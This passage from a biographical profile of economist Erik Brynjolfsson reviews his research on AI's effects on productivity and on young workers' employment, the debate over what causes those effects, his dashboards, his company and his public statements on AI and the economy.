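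He also thinks imitating humans is a modest ambition for AI. If every job in ancient Greece had been automated, he argues, the Greeks would not have had to work, but they would still have had clay pots and horse-drawn carts and no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

Brynjolfsson blames the choice of automation on the incentives of three groups. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know a task is possible if a human can do it. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing task than to redesign the business, and labor is usually their largest cost. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top American federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. A company that makes $1 billion in profit with a thousand employees therefore generates much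 more tax than one that makes the same profit with none. He would tax work and capital more equally and subsidize training, which companies neglect because a trained worker can leave for a competitor.

A serious objection is that nobody can reliably sort technologies into the two kinds. The same program may replace one worker and help another, or do either depending on how a manager uses it. Brynjolfsson concedes that most technologies have elements of both and that no official could classify them in advance. He replies that governments needn't try, since equal taxes and support for training would encourage augmentation without anyone having to define it. This answer works for taxes but less well for his advice to researchers, which is to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for systems that exceed what people can do alone, because a machine can exceed human abilities and still leave people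 with nothing to do.

### Generative AI at Work

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant for customer-support agents at a large software company. The assistant was built on an early OpenAI language model and trained further on the company's own conversations. It followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. In effect, it gave the other agents access to what the best agents knew.

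The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting for it. "Generative AI at Work," published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2025, covers 5,172 agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. For less skilled and less experienced agents, the increase was about 30%. New agents also learned faster. After two months on the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had worked there for more than six months. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

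This study gives much better evidence of cause and effect than the firm studies of the 1990s, because it follows the same people in the same job before and after they got the tool. However, the company decided who got access when, so the timing was not purely random. Because the study covers only one company, it can't show what happens to employment or pay in the occupation as a whole, which depends partly on how much more support customers want when it gets cheaper. It also can't show whether top agents will keep producing good examples if the tool passes their advantage on to other agents.

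### Canaries in the Coal Mine

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied employment across the economy in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which they first released in August 2025. The title compares young workers in jobs that AI can do to the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas, because these workers might be the first to feel AI's effects.

The current version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's monthly payroll records, without names. Its main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that used ADP for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists rank occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up, and divide them into fifths. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed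 fifth, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed. The economists then track employment in each fifth, by age, from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, which is the gap reported in the headlines. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline came from reduced hiring, as young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than others.

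The published estimates of the gap were 13% in August 2025, 16% in November 2025 and 19% in August 2026, but they do not form a single series. The 13% and 16% came from a regression that compares workers within the same firm, so that a company's general troubles don't count as an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, explain that the 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates. By that measure, the gap was 15% in the data to July 2025, so it has widened by four points.

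The within-firm result has since weakened. After the original release, the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in some missing codes. With the first version's rules for selecting firms, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is now less than half the original figure and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up. This is a reason to put less weight on the original headline number, though the simple gap is as clear as before.

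### The dispute over the cause

Several other things happened to young workers at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work may have made beginners harder to train. The pandemic had also disrupted the schooling of people who were now looking for their first jobs.

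Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether overhiring explained their results by leaving out computer occupations, and then by leaving out technology firms. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the results, and leaving out technology firms shrank them slightly. To test other explanations, they calculated how much young workers' employment had changed in each occupation, then measured how strongly AI exposure still predicted that change after accounting for the rival cause. The table gives the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms with records back to 2018.

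| Adjusted for | Employment gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference, but the measure of sensitivity to them dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, which is a better argument against interest rates as the cause of the gap.

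Adjusting for education matters much more. It halves the gap, and the estimate with all three adjustments is not statistically significant. This may be because something unrelated to AI has hurt the market for graduates. Or AI may be best at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. They treat the two estimates, roughly 9 and 18 points, as the ends of a range.

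The pandemic boom explains only part of the fall. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since dropped by about 30. The first 13 points of that drop had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. AI probably did not cause the earliest part of this later decline. The notes to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* report that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier losses to other factors.

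The strongest evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude model hand over a task completely or work on it with the model's help. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly collaborate. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, which is what "The Turing Trap" would predict. AI can also help beginners who have jobs without leading employers to hire more of them. This helps explain how novices could gain most from AI at one software company while employment of young customer service workers fell across ADP's clients.

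The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reviews several conflicting results from other researchers. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method with ADP's data and still found a link with AI exposure, so the disagreement may come from the data.

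ADP's clients also differ from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points, but they differ for education, health and public administration. So the decline looks real in white-collar industries, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to every young American in an exposed job.

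AI has not produced an obvious rise in unemployment either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates. This is compatible with the ADP results, since a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes another job is not unemployed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggested in November that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

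### The August 2026 remarks on jobs

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson told *The Washington Post*, "There is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction." Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes the interview at length, and its headline implies that he had changed his mind.

Brynjolfsson had not changed his position, at least since the first version of the study. Thompson reported in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that this version already found steady or rising employment among older workers and in less exposed jobs. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen again described the employment of experienced workers as stable. The emphasis did change, as the November abstract began its findings with the losses of young workers, while the August 2026 abstract puts the absence of widespread displacement first. In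 the same interview, Brynjolfsson called the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening," and warned that companies that hire no juniors will later have no seniors.

His current forecast differs more clearly from his view in 2011, when he and McAfee partly blamed computers for high unemployment. He now expects much more capable AI by 2030, faster productivity growth and an unemployment rate within its historical range. This is his own judgment. The payroll study contains no predictions, and stable employment up to June 2026 is limited evidence of how more powerful systems will affect jobs.

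### The AI Economic Indicators

The lab launched the AI Economic Indicators, a free website, on June 10, 2026, so that anyone could follow such changes without waiting for the next paper. "We are flying blind into one of the most consequential periods in world history," Brynjolfsson said in the announcement (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The site opened with three dashboards.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries Dashboard updates the payroll results every month. According to the lab's research note, revised on August 10, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by 1.1% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed fifth. For workers aged 22 to 25, it had shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. The dashboard's July 22 update added figures by sex. In the most exposed fifth, employment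 had fallen by 4.5% a year among young women and 2.5% among young men. Young women also did worse than young men in the least exposed jobs, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But about 44% of young women work in the most exposed fifth, compared with 32% of young men.

The Adoption Monitor collects surveys of who uses AI. Use by individuals has generally risen, although some recent surveys show a fall in use at work. Over the next three years, firms expect to use more of every kind of AI except text generation, which is already common.

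The third dashboard, the Transformation Tracker (originally the Takeoff Tracker), monitors 12 indicators for signs that AI is about to cause explosive economic growth. It was inspired by the economist William Nordhaus, who in 2021 examined the possibility of an "economic singularity" and concluded that it was not near. As of May 2026, seven indicators showed no evidence of such a change, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, but it has been rising for a long time, so its latest increase may have little to do with AI.

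Multifactor productivity, which the lab calls total factor productivity, is among the seven, and its growth shows no break from recent levels. But Brynjolfsson told the *Post* that productivity was having its best sustained stretch since the late 1990s, growing more than 2% a year. He was referring to output per hour, which also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker. Heavy spending on computers could therefore produce part of the improvement he sees, even if businesses have not yet become much better at using them.

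## Present posts, honors and public positions on AI

Brynjolfsson still directs the Digital Economy Lab, the job that brought him to Stanford, and he leads the university's work on transformative AI. He is also the Jerry Yang and Akiko Yamazaki Professor and a senior fellow at HAI, so he is based in a cross-disciplinary institute rather than an economics department.

Brynjolfsson is also the Ralph Landau Senior Fellow in Economic Growth at SIEPR and has secondary appointments as a professor by courtesy in the Department of Economics and at the Graduate School of Business. He has held these three posts since 2020, according to Stanford GSB. Alongside his Stanford posts, he is a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit through which many American economists first circulate their papers.

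The Stanford HAI directory also lists Brynjolfsson as associate director of the institute. But that title is missing from the biography on the same page, his SIEPR profile and his own website, so it is safer to call him a senior fellow.

He teaches a Stanford course called "The AI Awakening," about AI's implications for the economy and society. He also sits on the steering committee of the AI Index, HAI's annual report on the state of AI.

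His public service has mostly concerned AI and work. He and Tom Mitchell led a National Academies committee in 2017 and then warned in *Nature* that policymakers would "fly blind" without better data on AI and jobs. He used almost the same words nine years later when he launched the AI Economic Indicators. In September 2019 he testified on the future of work to a subcommittee of the House science committee. He and Mitchell then co-chaired a second National Academies committee, requested by Congress, which published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* in 2024.

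Brynjolfsson received the John D. C. Little Award, from the marketing section of the professional society INFORMS, for a paper in *Marketing Science*. In 2011 the INFORMS Information Systems Society made him a fellow for his contributions to its field. In 2015 he received the Herb Simon Award from Rajk College in Budapest, which gives it to business scholars who have influenced its students. That year he and McAfee shared an award for digital thinking from Thinkers50, which ranks writers on management. The University of Turku in Finland awarded him an honorary doctorate in 2020. His AI2050 fellowship, from 2022, pays for research on how AI could benefit society by 2050. It is funded by the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who had been on the advisory board of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

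### Workhelix

Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix with McAfee, Daniel Rock and James Milin. The company applies his task-by-task method to its clients' jobs.

Brynjolfsson described his work with clients in McKinsey's *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, a 2026 interview. He starts with a client's own data, in which the best performers often produce 10 to 20 times as much as others. If a company can record what those people do and teach it to everyone else, he said, it has "an easy win." This is the lesson of his customer-support study, which he thinks some employers have misread. They told him they could now hire fewer highly skilled agents because the tool had brought the weaker ones almost up to the same level. He called this short-sighted, since the tool's knowledge came from the skilled agents.

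He also tries to talk managers out of judging AI by the jobs it removes. One chief financial officer told him that her company needed a better measure of the return on AI, and he agreed. She then said she would count the jobs cut in each department. He would rather companies measured output, including better service, new products and lower staff turnover.

Workhelix gives Brynjolfsson a commercial interest in AI adoption and in his own view that AI pays off only when companies reorganize. He is open about this, and mentioned the company when Krugman interviewed him. McAfee disclosed it in a footnote to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*, an essay on Brynjolfsson's productivity claims, though the footnote also invites readers to get in touch.

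Brynjolfsson reached this view in the 1990s, long before he had Workhelix to promote, and he isn't uncritical of AI. In January 2025, Axios ran an article with his comments under the headline "Billions Of Dollars Are Being Wasted On AI, Stanford Expert Says." But Workhelix offers to fix that kind of waste, so it makes sense to check his more hopeful claims against official figures and economists with no stake in the company.

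### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson and Gordon, who had debated the future of growth at TED in 2013, registered their bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. Brynjolfsson predicts that productivity in the private nonfarm business sector will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thinks that rate is out of line with the historical record. Wladawsky-Berger reported in 2021 that the loser will give $400 to GiveWell charities. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet."

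Recent productivity growth favored Gordon. It had averaged only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson needed the rate to rise by more than 60% to win. Over the nearly ten years of the bet, growth of 1.8% a year would raise output per hour by about 19%, compared with about 11% at the earlier rate.

Since the bet is about an average, only the productivity levels at the start and the end matter. Measured productivity jumped in 2020, when the pandemic put many low-paid service workers out of work, and later fell back. Such swings don't affect the outcome unless one is still under way in late 2029.

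The bet is a good test of Brynjolfsson's optimism about growth, but a weaker test of his reasons for it. He could win because companies bought more equipment, or because the pandemic pushed them to reorganize and go digital. Even Gordon expected a small gain from those pandemic changes. Brynjolfsson could also lose while AI was working well, if the investment phase of the J-curve lasted into the 2030s.

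### Is the AI gain visible yet?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that "the AI productivity take-off is finally visible." *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes his evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while a running estimate put fourth-quarter economic growth at an annual rate of 3.7%. If output rises quickly and employment hardly rises, each worker must be producing more.

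Brynjolfsson estimated from these figures that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He argued that the country was moving from the J-curve's investment phase to a "harvest phase." He said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth, and that political or monetary shocks could cancel the gains.

*The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Brynjolfsson calls the combination of high output and low labor input a "decoupling." He and McAfee used the same word as a warning in 2013. This time he presented it as good news, though slow hiring is as unwelcome to job seekers now as it was then.

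The revision adds less to the case than it seems to. American employers have nearly 160 million people on their payrolls, so 403,000 fewer jobs is a change of about a quarter of one percent, which can account for only about a quarter of a point of the 2.7% productivity growth. According to Marketplace, the official figure for 2024 was also 2.7%. If both numbers are right, productivity was growing well above its old average but did not speed up in 2025.

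That weekend Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," echoing Solow's remark about computers. He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven technology giants. He added that there might or might not be a J‑curve effect for AI.

That "maybe not" is hard to dispute, because weak figures would still be consistent with the J-curve and strong ones could have other causes. The Decoder pointed out that the data are noisy and that the growth might come from building AI infrastructure rather than using AI. A new data center adds to national output while it is being built, whether or not its customers ever become more productive.

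Stephen Brown of Capital Economics had better evidence for Brynjolfsson's side. In the information and communication industries, output had risen while employment fell. Brown accepted that companies first cut jobs because they had hired too many people during the pandemic, but the cuts had continued through a boom. He concluded that AI was making a large contribution to productivity growth. One would expect AI to help these industries first, but they also gain most directly from other companies' spending on AI.

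Brynjolfsson's collaborators did not all interpret the figures the same way. In 2023 he, Martin Baily and Anton Korinek had argued in a Brookings article that generative AI would greatly raise productivity, because knowledge work dominates the American economy. But McAfee reports that Rock, who also expects Brynjolfsson to win the bet, thinks generative AI is still too young to show up in the national statistics and that the AI behind the recent gains is probably the machine learning of the 2010s. Chad Syverson, the third author of the J-curve papers, wrote in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group that it was "still early". Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, had also called the effect on productivity uncertain in *The AI Moment?* (February 2026).

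The latest official figures are good but not conclusive. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), although manufacturing productivity grew only 0.3%. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. These figures imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the previous three quarters. The strong third quarter therefore lifted growth for the year above the 1.8% that Brynjolfsson needs, but it was still below his estimate for 2025.

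He has been more careful since February. In the McKinsey interview, he described "early signs" in the national statistics and said some companies were seeing large gains, but that these were not yet widespread. That fits the evidence better than the *Financial Times* headline did.

### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, Brynjolfsson and three other economists released a short public statement on AI and the economy. The other organizers were Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto; Korinek, a University of Virginia professor on leave at Anthropic; and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

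The statement makes three points, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reprints:

1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Large-scale job displacement is among the risks, and major gains in living standards are among the opportunities.
3. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes, and to build incentives and institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

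The third point is close to Brynjolfsson's argument in "The Turing Trap," and he repeated it at the launch when he called for AI that would "complement humans rather than simply imitate them." Korinek said the need to hurry arose because societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

The most surprising signature was from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts his view with Brynjolfsson's. In 2024 Acemoglu wrote that it was "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks AI was then meant to perform, while Brynjolfsson speaks of "massive productivity gains" and has said that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzle him. But Acemoglu has lately become more worried about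 near-term disruption, and he wants to redirect AI to benefit workers. The MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that all of the center's co-directors, including Acemoglu, signed.

The signatories could agree because the statement commits them to so little. It contains no forecast stronger than "may" or "could" and no particular policy. Lichtenberg, who writes for *Fortune*, took it as an admission by economists that they are "flying blind." The long list of names is good evidence that leading economists now take very powerful AI seriously, but it gives governments almost no guidance on which laws to pass. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and their employers would have much to gain or lose from any resulting policies.

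Slok did not sign. A week earlier he had criticized measures of AI exposure, one of the tools economists would need for the job. He compared five. Two use records of what people do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot. The other three use experts' judgments of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness for each task, and counts of AI skills mentioned in job advertisements. These three give systematically higher figures because they don't account for whether anyone has adopted AI or whether it would be worth the cost. The five measures differ most for jobs that people often call endangered, such as telemarketer, tax preparer and writer.

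This matters for Brynjolfsson's research on young workers because it depends on ranking occupations by exposure to AI, and a different ranking would put some occupations in a different group. The research still has value, but a result that holds under several measures deserves more trust than one that depends on a particular measure.

Two weeks before the statement, *The Atlantic* had published Annie Lowrey's profile of Brynjolfsson, "The Man Who Saw AI Coming." Lichtenberg cites its observation that he has a remarkable knack for getting people who disagree to work together, and the list of signatories supports this. Lowrey begins with the stagnation debate of the early 2010s. In the Czech translation published by the weekly Respekt, she writes that the data supported Cowen and Gordon, but Brynjolfsson thought they were wrong. The title fits his early forecasts of the technology better than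 his forecasts of productivity growth, because Gordon was right about productivity in the 2010s.

### Transformative AI and the concentration of power

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal had already listed nine "grand challenges" they want economists to study. Some are ordinary economic subjects under extreme conditions, such as growth and the distribution of income when machines can do most work. Others are subjects that economists have mostly left to other fields, including AI safety, who holds decision-making power, and what would give people's lives meaning if they no longer needed to work. The three also put together a book for the NBER, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). The NBER lists its publication date as September 4, 2026, but sources differ.

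Brynjolfsson and some thirty others, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. To measure it, they gave equal weight to ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including knowledge, reasoning and long-term memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, though both models are now old. GPT-5's results were very uneven, strong in mathematics but close to zero for storing new memories, so an average score can hide a gap that would matter a great deal to an employer.

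The definition fits poorly with "The Turing Trap," in which Brynjolfsson urged researchers to stop measuring AI against human ability. The two do not contradict each other outright, since one can measure progress toward a goal without recommending it. But AI companies compete on published scores, and a score for resemblance to an educated adult could encourage the imitation he warned against.

Brynjolfsson told McKinsey "We are not ready" when asked about preparing for a change on this scale. He said companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on making AI more capable, but very little goes into understanding what it will do to employment, wages, power or meaning. He is optimistic about productivity but worries about "inequality and centralization of power," which he had already connected in "The Turing Trap." In 2025 he wrote about AI and democracy with four coauthors, including former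 secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

He has also argued that copyright law does not always reward people when AI models learn from their work and use it. If creators get too little, they will produce less, and future models will have less to learn from. But giving them too much control will leave others with less reason to use the tools. He wants a new balance, though in the interview he did not propose a specific rule.

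He told McKinsey about a Stanford senior who came to his office without a job lined up and asked, "Is my generation doomed?" He said that he did not want to sugarcoat it and that "a lot of jobs" were being destroyed. This can be consistent with his remark in August that there was no economy-wide job destruction, since some jobs can disappear while the total holds steady. He also saw new opportunities and advised young people to show more initiative and create their own jobs. This may be good advice for a Stanford graduate, but it does much less to address the concentration of power, which no one can escape through individual initiative.
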